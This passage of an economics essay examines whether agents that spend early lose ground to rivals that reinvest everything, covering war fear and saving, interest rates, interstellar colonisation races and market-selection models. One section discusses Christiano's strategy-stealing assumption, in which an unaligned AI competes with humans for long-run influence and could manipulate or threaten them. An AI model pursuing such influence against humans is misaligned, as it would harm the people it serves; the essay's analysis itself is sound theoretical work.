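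These adjustments make it less likely that fearful people saved less only because they were poorer or more anxious in general, but they don't show that the fear came before the low saving. People with no savings may feel that events are out of their control and so expect the worst, including war. In the autumn of 1990, with the American economy in recession and Iraqi troops in Kuwait, a worker worried about losing a job could have been both short of money and afraid of war. Unlike with the families in Malawi, researchers couldn't observe an outside cause that made these people more or less afraid.

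It is also unclear whether the respondents expected to die in a nuclear war or survive one. Those who expected to die had less reason to save, while those who expected to survive had reason to stock up on food and tools, though perhaps not to leave money in a bank. Many people may not have connected their beliefs about nuclear war with their decisions about saving. Americans' actions in those years often didn't match their stated beliefs about nuclear war, which would make any effect of those beliefs on saving harder to detect.

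Researchers could learn more by asking whether fear of war reduced saving most among people with children or other heirs. If people without heirs responded just as strongly, savers would seem to be treating war mainly as a risk to their own lives. If people with heirs responded more, this would support the idea that a shared catastrophe also removes a reason to save that remains when people expect only their own deaths, which is to leave money to their heirs.

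### Dated prophecies and interest rates

A prediction with a fixed date allows a sharper test of belief than a survey question about fear. In a field experiment, Augenblick and colleagues (2016) offered money to people who believed in a doomsday predicted for May 2011, to be paid after that date. Ordinary impatience aside, someone who prefers $10 today to $100 after the date must either think the world has less than a one in ten chance of surviving past it or doubt that the experimenters will pay.

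Such a choice is most useful for testing whether people who announce the end of the world believe it. It is a much worse measure of saving, because a small payment from a stranger puts no pension or house at risk. People who expect the world to end on a known day also have different reasons to spend than people who face a small risk for decades. Members of a religious group may refuse later money because accepting it would look like betraying their faith.

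Financial markets offer a way to study much larger sums. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have examined what expectations about advanced AI would mean for real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. The connection follows from the formula for how fast an agent's spending should grow, (r − ρ − h)/γ. Suppose everyone in an economy is alike, and let g be the rate at which their spending grows. Rearranging the formula then gives the interest rate at which they are willing to hold the economy's savings:

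r = ρ + h + γg.

If everyone came to expect an extra 1 per cent chance each year that humanity would end, people would want to save less, and the real interest rate would have to rise by one percentage point to keep them saving as much as before. If they instead expected AI to make them richer, so that their spending grew by an extra percentage point a year, they would also want to save less, and with γ = 2 the interest rate would rise by two points. Expecting a higher risk of extinction and expecting faster growth therefore both raise interest rates.

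High interest rates alone don't show whether people expect extinction or explosive growth. They may not reflect either expectation, since companies that borrow heavily to build data centres also push rates up. Low long-term rates would be more informative, because they would suggest that investors as a whole don't expect either outcome soon.

One exception is a catastrophe that would leave people alive but much poorer. It would lower g, and people who feared it would want to save more. If some investors expected extinction and others expected to survive in poverty, their effects on the interest rate could cancel out, and the rate would look normal even though many investors expected a disaster.

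## Can an agent with other goals keep pace by postponing them?

Families in Malawi who came to expect longer lives saved more, presumably to spend the money later rather than because they valued growth for its own sake. An agent could go much further by reinvesting everything, as a fitness maximiser does, and turning to its other goals only when it has little left to gain by growing. If postponement works, agents that don't value descendants above all needn't decline, though Hanson expects them to. Whether it works depends on which goals can wait and how likely the agent is to stop existing while it waits.

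### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, since they could expand at close to full speed and create the happy lives afterwards.

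Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes. A probe settles at a star, makes fuel and launching equipment there, and sends out more probes. To do this alone, it needs an artificial intelligence, star charts and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to eventually create happy lives might add one part in a billion to this. Data is also a small part of a probe's mass compared with its engines, fuel and shielding, so Shulman guessed that the instruction would slow travel by perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is a delay of about four days at nearly the speed of light.

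A four-day delay would rarely decide who gets a star, because meteorites, supernovae and uneven distances between stars would cause much larger delays on both sides. The race is also finite, because distant galaxies are receding as the universe expands and probes can only ever reach those within some billions of light years. As in the slow leak described earlier, the loss depends on the rate of spending multiplied by the length of the contest, and here that product stays tiny. In an endless race, even a lag of one trillionth would be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light years the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would surround them and take nearly everything beyond.

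The Eudaimonians must also still want happy lives when they arrive. Living things mutate as they reproduce, but machines can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors. Shulman expects this to make serious changes many orders of magnitude rarer. Error correction answers much of Bostrom's worry about value drift, at least for machines with fixed instructions, but it offers less protection to minds that learn and reconsider what they want.

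Hanson's frontier colonists use up vast resources for small gains in speed. In Shulman's version, Locusts might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. The Eudaimonians would make similar sacrifices early on if that gained them enough stars. Near the end, with few stars left to win, they would stop and keep the remaining resources for people to live on.

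Hanson commented that the plan would work for colonists patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else at first, but "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Both remarks seem right, so the argument applies only to agents that can make a plan and reliably stick to it.

### Patience without spaceships

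In 2013 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the same case for any agent that cares about the future. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to start by making people happy while the second expanded unchecked. On this view, such an agent has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them whatever its values are, so selection favours patience rather than selfishness.

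History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offered two explanations. Animals, including humans, mostly follow drives and habits and rarely work backwards from a distant aim. They also can't pass their values on accurately. Children want different things from their parents, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff whose values gradually make its own more like the general population's again. Christiano expected machines that plan ahead and choose their successors' values to remove both obstacles.

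Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that patient agents may want terrible things, since religious and political fanatics also care intensely about the future. In one example, people who have humane values and care about the long run start as 1 per cent of a population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while people with short-term aims spread at a rate of 1. The humane group makes up 60 per cent of the population after ten periods. Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8. The humane group now peaks at about 20 per cent after eight periods and then declines.

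Crawford chose these rates for illustration and concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep the fastest rate forever. The example still shows that patience protects an agent only against less patient rivals. Patient rivals that spread faster for some other reason, such as ruthlessness or a simple message that appeals to frightened people, will overtake it.

Crawford also doubts that people who care about the long run will use their power as readily as others. They may hesitate to take drastic, irreversible steps because they worry about distant side effects and about whether their own values are right. Someone with only short-term aims can reshape institutions for personal advantage, with effects that last for generations. This caution is a competitive handicap that Shulman's figure of a trillionth does not include, since his Eudaimonians already know what they want and how to get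 it.

### How much humans could lose by spending first

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to a contest between humans and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. In the example, the AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent, divided into 99 equal groups that are each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99 per cent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

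The argument assumes that whatever the AI does to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources can do something analogous and gain about as much. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. He specifies *flexible* influence, which people can gather now and decide how to use later, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. He thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

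One of the eleven is that people also want things now. If the AI devotes all its resources to the future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might even take back by taxing savers.

The AI's advantage is a one-time gain only if people divide their resources once and then leave the long-term part alone, so that it can grow as fast as the AI's holdings. If people keep spending from the same fund every year, the loss compounds. Humans who began with 99 per cent of all resources and spent just 1 per cent of their holdings a year, while the AI spent nothing, would have only half of the total after about 460 years. Wei Dai objected in a comment on the post that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value, if people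 would on reflection have given the long term more weight.

Other failures on the list arise because humans are harder to preserve than a written goal. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips has that goal written in its program. An AI whose goal is to do whatever humans turn out to want needs those humans alive and thinking clearly. A rival could threaten them with an engineered plague, or manipulate them into wanting something else. Shulman allowed for probes that obey later messages from home, which would keep the instruction short. But the people sending the messages would still need protection while they decided, and that could take far more than a trillionth of the available resources.

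### Goals that cannot wait

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) argues that values that encourage expansion should be more common among the civilisations that control the most resources. Buhler considers this trivially true and asks how strong the effect is. It would be weak if agents with many different values all expanded first and pursued their other aims later. Buhler calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument" and finds Shulman's version thought-provoking but "far from unassailable".

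Shulman's race is between two civilisations that have each already agreed on a plan. But Buhler expects much more selection among agents within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless some group fixes the civilisation's values early and permanently. Eudaimonians who had to compete at home with impatient or more expansionist neighbours might never launch probes together.

Some values are also easier to postpone than others. A civilisation that wants happy people can pursue that goal after it has settled a star, so the goal needn't slow its expansion. One that hates to pollute space can't postpone its goal, because the expansion itself causes the pollution.

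Buhler has argued that concern about suffering is partly of this second sort. Programs that can suffer might be useful for building colonies, so a civilisation that refused to run them would have to find other methods from the start. It would also want to work out how to avoid terrible conflicts before it met potential opponents. It would have more to fear from an error in its goals, because a small mistake in a plan to create happy minds might create miserable ones. Colonists who valued happiness but didn't mind suffering could skip these precautions.

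Nobody has estimated how much such precautions would set an agent back. Shulman's figure of one trillionth covers the burden of carrying an instruction, not of obeying a moral constraint along the way. A comment on Buhler's post suggests that much depends on how many routes lead to advanced technology. If there are several, a civilisation can avoid a step it finds abhorrent and still develop the technology, but if the only route includes that step, it must either abandon its objection or fall behind. Another comment notes that with good enough engines, even mildly expansionist civilisations would travel at close to the speed of light, so being keener to expand would gain hardly anything.

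Many ordinary human goals can't wait, such as the violin maker's dinners and help for people alive now. Someone who wants less pain in the world can postpone spending, because money invested today may relieve far more pain in a century. But it won't relieve the pain of the violin maker's neighbour, so someone who wants this neighbour to suffer less can't wait that long.

Technology might make it possible to postpone some goals that can't be postponed now. Christiano mentions that people might be stored and revived later, which would let the violin maker postpone even her dinners. He thinks the extreme version is workable, but that most people would be very unhappy if it became necessary, and that it almost certainly won't. Without such storage, an agent that cares only about its own experiences or about people now living should spend while it or they can still benefit, and accept that its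 share will fall.

### How large a hazard postponement can bear

Even a goal that can wait may not be worth waiting for. Shulman and Christiano largely leave out the chance that the agent will end before it gets round to spending. The simplest case is an agent with no curvature (γ = 0), for which a second star full of happy people is worth as much as the first. Its holdings grow at rate r while it waits, but it discounts the eventual benefit at ρ + h, so waiting T years multiplies the expected value of its holdings by

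e^((r − ρ − h)T).

This is more than 1 when r exceeds ρ + h, so the agent should hold everything back. If r is lower, it should spend everything immediately. The table shows how ten years of waiting affects an agent that starts with 100 units, has no pure time preference and can grow by 10 per cent a year.

| Hazard per year | Chance of surviving ten years | Holdings if it survives | Expected value of waiting |
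|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 272 | 223 |
| 9% | 41% | 272 | 111 |
| 11% | 33% | 272 | 90 |
| 20% | 14% | 272 | 37 |

This agent behaves exactly like a fitness maximiser at a hazard of 9 per cent, but at 11 per cent it spends all it has and drops out of the competition. A small change in its prospects, or in its beliefs about them, can therefore determine whether it keeps pace.

Agents with more curvature start spending at lower hazards, as the earlier spending rates show. Full postponement therefore suits the Eudaimonians, who want as many happy lives as possible, much better than it suits someone who wants a steady supply of good dinners.

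As with the violin maker's school, the relevant risk is that the goal fails. If a meteorite destroys one Eudaimonian probe, thousands of others still carry the same instruction, and such losses slow the growth of Eudaimonians and Locusts alike. A flaw that every probe shares is more dangerous, and error correction won't remove the designers' mistakes because it preserves whatever they wrote.

A risk that threatens everyone makes it harder for the Eudaimonians to match the Locusts. Suppose a new technology would raise a civilisation's growth from 5 to 6 per cent a year, but each civilisation that used it would add a 2 per cent yearly chance of destroying both. For a Eudaimonian with γ = 0, the extra growth isn't worth the extra risk. A Locust that cared only about its share among the survivors would use the technology anyway, because a disaster that destroyed both couldn't reduce that share.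 If the two started level and only the Locusts used it, there would be a 14 per cent chance that both survived the century, and the Locusts would then have 73 per cent of the total. Christiano lists this kind of recklessness as one way strategy-stealing can fail. He doubts that it matters much, because he thinks extinction is more likely to come from someone trying to kill everyone than from an accident, though he allows that new technology could change this.

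### Wine that improves for ever

A low hazard creates the opposite problem. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, about when to drink a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that keeps improving forever. Whichever day the owner picks, the wine would be better a day later, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

An agent with γ = 0 is in the same position if its growth rate always exceeds ρ + h. Suppose it has 100 units, no pure time preference, 5 per cent growth and a 2 per cent hazard. If it plans to spend after 500 years, it has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting that long, and would then have 7.2 trillion units. The plan's expected value is about 330 million units, compared with 100 from spending today. A plan to wait 501 years is better still. An agent that reasons this way every year will keep pace with the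 fitness maximisers for as long as it lasts, but will almost certainly end without having spent anything.

In one puzzle of this kind, from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004), God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven in return for one day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and so on every evening. Each bargain looks good, but if he accepts them all he stays in Hell forever. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls this pattern "discontinuity at infinity", where each choice in an endless series seems reasonable but the whole series leads to something much worse than the values it seemed to be approaching.

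An agent can avoid postponing forever if it can bind itself. The owner of the wine might give it to a friend with orders to open it on a certain birthday. There is no best birthday to choose, but any of them is better than never. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks this defence has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it. Either way, an agent that means to postpone would be wise to fix a stopping rule in advance. Shulman's probes could carry one in the same protected instructions as their goal.

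### When to stop growing

In practice, growth slows down. A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume rises with the cube of its age. After t years its yearly growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 per cent after a century but only 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. The growth rate eventually falls below any constant hazard rate. If the Eudaimonians had γ = 0 and no pure time preference, and had to choose a single date to stop expanding and start creating happy lives everywhere, they should choose the date when 3/t falls to the hazard rate h.

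With a hazard of one in a million a year, they should stop waiting after 3 million years. By then, even if they spread at close to the speed of light, they would have filled less than a ten-billionth of the volume they could fill in 10 billion years. Waiting 10 billion years would be worthwhile only if the hazard were at most about three in ten billion a year. The hazard might well fall as they spread, because few disasters could affect colonies many light years apart, but a shared flaw in their instructions could affect all of them.

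The Eudaimonians can start pursuing their own goals in some places while still expanding in others. A star far behind the frontier can do almost nothing to speed up the probes at the front. Saving its resources no longer brings any growth worth waiting for, so even a slight hazard is reason enough to start using them. Hanson's comment on Shulman describes the same rule, under which colonists use a star once it is too far behind to affect the race. Happy lives would then spread outwards from the centre, some distance behind the probes, and most of them could begin long before the race was over.

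An agent also has no reason to keep postponing a goal once it can afford to complete it. If the violin maker needs 1,000 units to endow her school for good, has 100 and earns 10 per cent a year, she should stop saving after 23 years, because more money would add nothing. If the project has a 2 per cent risk of failing each year, she has a 63 per cent chance of reaching that point.

Running out of territory is less certain to end the postponement, because the Locusts will still be nearby. A commenter on Shulman's argument asked whether colonists could defend a settled star with few resources. If they can't, they may have to keep putting everything into weapons and never get to create happy lives. Shulman thought that the great distances between stars would help defenders, and that colonists in danger could at least use up their resources quickly. They would then have to give up slower, more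 productive plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that the same energy could run more computation.

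## Do agents that spend early lose to rivals that reinvest everything?

An agent that spends early because its goals can't be postponed loses ground to a rival that reinvests everything, as long as the two compete. But the danger that makes it spend early may also end the competition.

### A race with a 2 per cent hazard

Suppose two agents start with 100 units each and earn 10 per cent a year on whatever they reinvest. One reinvests everything. The other has a hazard of 2 per cent a year, no pure time preference and a curvature γ of 1, so by the earlier formula it spends 2 per cent of its holdings a year. The spender's wealth grows at 8 per cent a year and its rival's at 10, so after t years the spender has e^(−0.02t) times as much as its rival. After fifty years the spender has 5,460 units and its rival has 14,841, and the spender's share of the total has fallen from 50 per cent to 27.

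If the hazard is something that would destroy both agents, such as a war, the chance that the race is still on after t years is also e^(−0.02t). The spender's wealth as a fraction of its rival's therefore always equals the chance that the race lasts that long. The last column of the table shows that chance if the true hazard is only 0.2 per cent.

| Year | Spender's wealth relative to rival's | Spender's share of the total | Chance the race is still on (hazard 2%) | Chance the race is still on (hazard 0.2%) |
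|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 27% | 37% | 90% |
| 100 | 14% | 12% | 14% | 82% |
| 230 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 37% |

If both agents face the same end and the spender has judged its likelihood correctly, the chance that the spender's wealth falls to a fraction x of its rival's before the end is x. It has a 50 per cent chance of falling to half its rival's wealth and a 1 per cent chance of falling to a hundredth. On average, it holds 31 per cent of their combined wealth at the end.

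The two numbers match because this agent divides its starting wealth among future dates in proportion to its chance of reaching them. It sets aside 1 per cent for the time after year 230 because only 1 per cent of its expected lifetime lies beyond that date. The end has an even chance of coming within 35 years. By then the spender would have used 375 units on things it values, while its rival, which saves everything for later, would have built up 3,200 units.

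Other spenders are more likely to fall far behind. With γ = 2, an agent facing the same hazard spends 6 per cent a year and has a 22 per cent chance of falling to a hundredth of its rival's wealth. If the original agent also had a pure time preference of 2 per cent, its chance would be 10 per cent. Both agents spend more than the hazard alone would lead them to, which makes them more likely to fall that far behind before the race ends.

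### Private ends and mistaken ones

Suppose the hazard threatens only the spender, and an heir takes over its holdings when it dies. If the heir faces the same hazard and also wants only things it can enjoy itself, it too will spend 2 per cent a year. Because the hazard never ends the contest, the line keeps falling further behind, even though every member may have judged its own prospects correctly. After 230 years it has a hundredth of the rival's wealth, and after 500 years about one part in 22,000. Over a typical lifetime of fifty years, each member loses about as much ground as the spender in a contest that ends for both sides at once, but here the losses compound from one owner to the next.

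Heirs who share a lasting project, such as the violin maker's school, would spend far less. If an agent's holdings are destroyed along with it, a large group of such agents loses another 2 per cent a year. A group of rivals exposed to the same danger loses the same percentage, so the ratio between the groups falls no faster than before.

An agent can also misjudge the hazard of a common end. If it believes the hazard is 2 per cent when it is really 0.2 per cent, it has a 63 per cent chance of falling to a hundredth of its rival's wealth. In the median case, it has about a thousandth of its rival's wealth when the end comes. If it believes the hazard is 0.2 per cent when it is really 2 per cent, it protects its share of wealth but spends too little on its goals. After 35 years, it would have used only 59 units on them, compared with 375 for an agent that knew the true hazard.

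These figures assume that the agent never changes its mind, although each year without disaster is evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose it starts out thinking that hazards of 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent a year are equally likely. It then expects to last 275 years, so it begins by spending only 0.36 per cent a year and adjusts this rate as it survives. If the lower hazard is true, its chance of falling to a hundredth is 1.1 per cent. If it starts out 90 per cent sure of the higher hazard, the chance is still only 1.9 per cent. The large loss therefore comes more from failing to learn than from starting out too pessimistic.

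### When one household ends up with all the capital

In this race, growth stays at 10 per cent however much the two agents accumulate. In most economic models, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. A small difference in patience then has a more drastic effect.

The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in a 1928 paper on saving that a society whose members differ in patience would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed this for an economy that has stopped changing and in which households can't borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages.

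This follows from the earlier rule that spending grows at the rate (r − ρ − h)/γ. While the interest rate is above the most patient household's discount rate, that household keeps adding capital, which pushes the interest rate down until the two rates are equal. The interest rate is then below everyone else's discount rate, so the other households are using up their savings. Households in the model never die, but a family whose members each face a 2 per cent hazard and ignore their heirs behaves like one with a discount rate of 2 per cent.

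Suppose such a family has γ = 1, earns wages of 100 units a year and has savings of 833, and that a more patient household has brought the interest rate down to 1 per cent. The family's best plan is to start by spending 150 units a year and cut that by 1 per cent each year. After 41 years its spending has fallen to 100 and its savings are gone, and from then on it lives on its wages.

This is worse for the spender than the race, in which its holdings grow for as long as it survives. Hayashi describes the intermediate case, in which the interest rate is constant and households generally divide into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to a subsistence level. More than one household can grow rich if the rate is high enough, but only the most patient can once the rate falls with the return on capital.

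Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved a stronger version of Becker's result. Whatever the starting distribution of capital, the most patient household owns all of it after some finite time, and the economy then approaches Becker's steady state. Their proof treats time as continuous. In discrete-time models, interest rates can keep fluctuating from one period to the next. Mitra and Sorger cite examples in which a less patient household's capital does not converge to zero, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

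### How far wages protect the spender

A household can lose all its capital and still have a sizeable income. If wages make up 60 per cent of total income and two households do equal work, the one without capital receives 30 per cent of the total each year. It may even gain when its rival saves, because more capital makes labour more productive. In a common version of the model, in which capital always earns 40 per cent of income, doubling the capital stock raises wages by about a third.

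The protection depends on the rule against borrowing. Mitra and Sorger contrast Becker's model with Truman Bewley's 1982 model, in which people can borrow against future earnings. In Bewley's model, the less patient households eventually consume nothing, because they owe their later wages to creditors. An impatient household is therefore safer if nobody will lend to it, or if the law cancels debts that would take its whole income.

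Wages also protect the spender only while others need its work. If uploads drove wages down to subsistence, as Bostrom fears, an agent that had spent its capital would have only those wages to live on.

New arrivals can help less patient agents keep some capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model a steady inflow of people who start with nothing. For capital per head to stay constant, those who already own some must keep adding to it, so the interest rate has to stay above the most patient agents' discount rate. If it is far enough above, somewhat less patient people also save. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient agents end up with all the capital, as Ramsey expected, or less patient people keep some. Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy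 from the first outcome to the second without confiscating the most patient agents' wealth.

### Accurate beliefs can make up for impatience

Becker's households differ in patience. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, also let households disagree about which events are likely. They assume complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event, and a total income that stays within fixed limits. Under these conditions, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who keeps a lasting share of consumption, and attitudes to risk make no difference.

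Wealth moves to traders with more accurate beliefs through something like a series of bets. For example, two immortal traders each start with 100 units, and every year an event has an even chance of happening. The first trader knows this and each year splits its wealth equally between claims that pay if the event happens and claims that pay if it doesn't. The second thinks the chance is 60 per cent and splits its wealth 60 to 40. If the event happens in the first year, those who bet on it share the 200 units in proportion to their stakes, so the first trader gets 90.9 and the second 109.1. If it doesn't happen, the first gets 111.1 and the second 88.9. After one year in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, the first trader has 4 per cent more than the second.

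The second trader loses ground at about 2 per cent a year, as fast as the spender in the race. It would roughly keep level with a short-lived trader that had accurate beliefs and a hazard of 2 per cent. If it put the chance at 70 per cent, it would lose ground at 8.7 per cent a year, and after fifty years the short-lived trader would typically be about 29 times richer. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) combines the two influences in a survival index, which is the logarithm of the trader's yearly discount factor minus a measure of the error in its beliefs. If a trader's index is below the highest one, its consumption eventually shrinks towards zero.

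A rival that never spends can also ruin itself by taking too much risk. In a betting game from the same survey, a correct bet on a coin toss doubles the stake. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything on heads each time gives the highest average wealth, 120 units for every 100 after one toss, but the chance of having anything left after ten tosses is 0.6 per cent. Putting 60 per cent of wealth on heads and 40 per cent on tails each time gives long-run growth of about 2 per cent per toss. Only the second gambler is a fitness maximiser, although neither spends anything.

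Blume and Easley found in 1992 that the investor whose wealth grows fastest eventually owns everything. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) explain that an investor is certain to grow fastest if it saves at least as large a share of its wealth as anyone else and is the only one to divide its investments according to the true probabilities. Being rational is not enough, because a rational investor who avoids risk may grow more slowly than someone following a rule that no rational investor would choose.

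The economist Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that a race goes to the relatively fastest "even if all the competitors loaf". Markets can only select from the agents that take part, so an agent that spends early doesn't lose to an ideal fitness maximiser unless one is competing.

### When selection favours someone else

The result for patience and accuracy can fail if some bets are impossible. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two traders have the same patience and a curvature γ of 0.5, and can buy only one asset. The realist correctly expects it to double their money, and the optimist expects it to triple. At this curvature, people save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist saves more each year. The realist's share of their joint wealth falls from a half at the first date to 2.5 per cent at the tenth. If they could bet directly on the size of the return, the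 realist could take the optimist's money. In a less extreme version of the example where such bets exist, the optimist vanishes.

Markets would have a similar gap for any disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. A believer could borrow from a doubter and promise to repay the money if the world goes on, but that is another way of spending early. So as long as no such disaster happens, an agent that ignores a real risk of one grows richer relative to an agent that takes the risk into account. After five hundred years without a disaster, the agents that had prepared for one would be poor, whether their fear had been mistaken or everyone had just been lucky.

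Growth can also overturn the ranking. Blume and Easley's result about attitudes to risk assumes that everyone's combined consumption stays within fixed limits. If it instead grows at a rate g for ever, an agent's curvature, γ, matters too, because an agent that expects to be richer later has more reason to spend now. With equally accurate beliefs, the agent with the lowest value of ρ + h + γg wins. Suppose growth is 3 per cent a year and neither of two agents has any time preference. An agent with a hazard of 2 per cent and γ = 1 scores 5, and an immortal with γ = 2 scores 6, so the short-lived agent wins. The immortal would win if growth were below 2 per cent. A short expected future is therefore always a disadvantage against a rival that reinvests everything, but against other rivals it is a disadvantage only if other things are equal.

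Most of these models use a single parameter, γ, for both how much an agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven spending over time. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on a 2020 paper by the economist Jaroslav Borovička, covers what can happen when the two differ. The gap between the growth rates of two agents' wealth equals the gap between their investment returns minus the gap between their spending rates. An overly optimistic trader with almost no wealth left faces prices set by others and sees risky assets as underpriced. It holds more of them, which earns it the reward for bearing risk, and it may also save more. This can raise its share of wealth from near zero, so that both traders survive forever. That is possible only if traders dislike risk more than uneven spending. If the opposite is true, luck may decide which trader ends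 up with all the wealth.

Borovička's traders differ only in their beliefs, so the model doesn't cover an agent that spends because it expects a short future. But such an agent's wealth still grows by its investment returns minus its spending. If it spends 2 per cent of its holdings a year, it will keep pace with a rival that spends nothing as long as its investments grow two percentage points faster. It might achieve this through better information or by taking well-rewarded risks that its rival avoids.

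### Firms that pay out their profits

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximise profits, because the others lose money and close. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm has uncertain earnings and goes bankrupt if its capital runs out. Its manager decides how much to pay the owners and how much to keep in the firm.

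A manager who maximises the expected value of payments to the owners, discounted for delay, keeps all earnings until the firm reaches a certain size and then pays out whatever it earns above that. Returns fall as the firm grows, so beyond that size another unit of capital adds less than the owners would gain from taking it out. But Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm is certain to fail in finite time, because a firm that never grows beyond a fixed size will eventually have a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it.

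A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average may survive for ever, because its reserves tend to grow. Suppose a firm has 50 units of capital and earns 10 units a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If it pays out nothing, it has a 92 per cent chance of never failing. Paying out 5 units a year lowers this to 71 per cent, and paying out 9 lowers it to 22 per cent. If investors finance enough different kinds of firm, after a long time practically all surviving firms will be ones that didn't maximise profits, even if new firms keep arriving.

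Here spending raises the hazard, whereas in the race the spender faced the same hazard whatever it did. An agent that pays out its reserves because it expects a short life may therefore shorten its life further. But the owners don't necessarily lose when the firm fails, because they have received the payments and can invest them in other firms. A family of investors might keep growing even though every company it owns eventually fails. The payments count as present spending for the firm, but they count as present spending for the owners only if the owners consume them.

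### How long selection takes

Even when selection favours one kind of agent, that agent may take longer to win out than the market lasts. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. If they are otherwise alike, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose out, but Yan's calculations with realistic figures showed that this takes an extremely long time. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate instead.

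In the coin example, a trader who puts an even chance at 52 per cent loses ground to a perfectly informed one at 0.08 per cent a year, so its share would take about 2,700 years to fall from 50 to 10 per cent. The spender in the race loses 2 per cent a year, so its share would fall that far in 110 years. Persistent spending at that rate is thus a much greater handicap than a small error in beliefs, though it still takes generations to matter.

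In *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that competition will eventually favour agents that care about the distant future and can plan for it, though he admits that it hasn't yet. Animals evolved brains that plan over part of a chase or a fight. Farmers had to learn to plan a year ahead, saving grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Today's organisations can manage modest plans over a few years but usually fail at longer ones. Hanson suspects that this is partly because of poor incentives. Managers may lose their careers if a five-year plan fails, but they can retire before anyone finds out that a fifty-year plan was wrong.

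Hanson welcomes the change because he thinks that agents with long views would stop neglecting risks to humanity's survival. He calls it a "race to the top" because each firm, family or nation benefits from learning to plan further ahead. If ordinary people can't be persuaded to take a long view, he suggests creating organisations that are free to reinvest all their assets and letting selection act on them. He has reservations about powerful organisations whose aims differ from those of the people alive at the time, but he fears that the future will otherwise stay neglected.

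The models support part of this prediction. Patience wins in Becker's economy, and reinvesting everything wins in the race. But Blume and Easley's results imply that an agent with a long view and bad forecasts can lose to one with a shorter view and good forecasts, which fits Hanson's emphasis on making long-term plans more reliable. Evolutionary finance, the field he cites on how such organisations would invest, is less useful on spending. According to Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, two of its main studies assume that everyone reinvests the same fraction of their winnings, so selection acts only on their choice of assets.

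Organisations with long views may also not have enough time to take over. If they started with 1 per cent of all wealth and grew two percentage points faster than everyone else, they would need about 230 years to own half. With a common hazard of 2 per cent a year, the contest has only a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. They might lower the hazard, as Hanson hopes, but they would have to do so while they were still a small minority. An organisation that cared only about its share among the survivors would have no reason to try, as with the Locusts and their dangerous technology.

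### Slower growth and secure property

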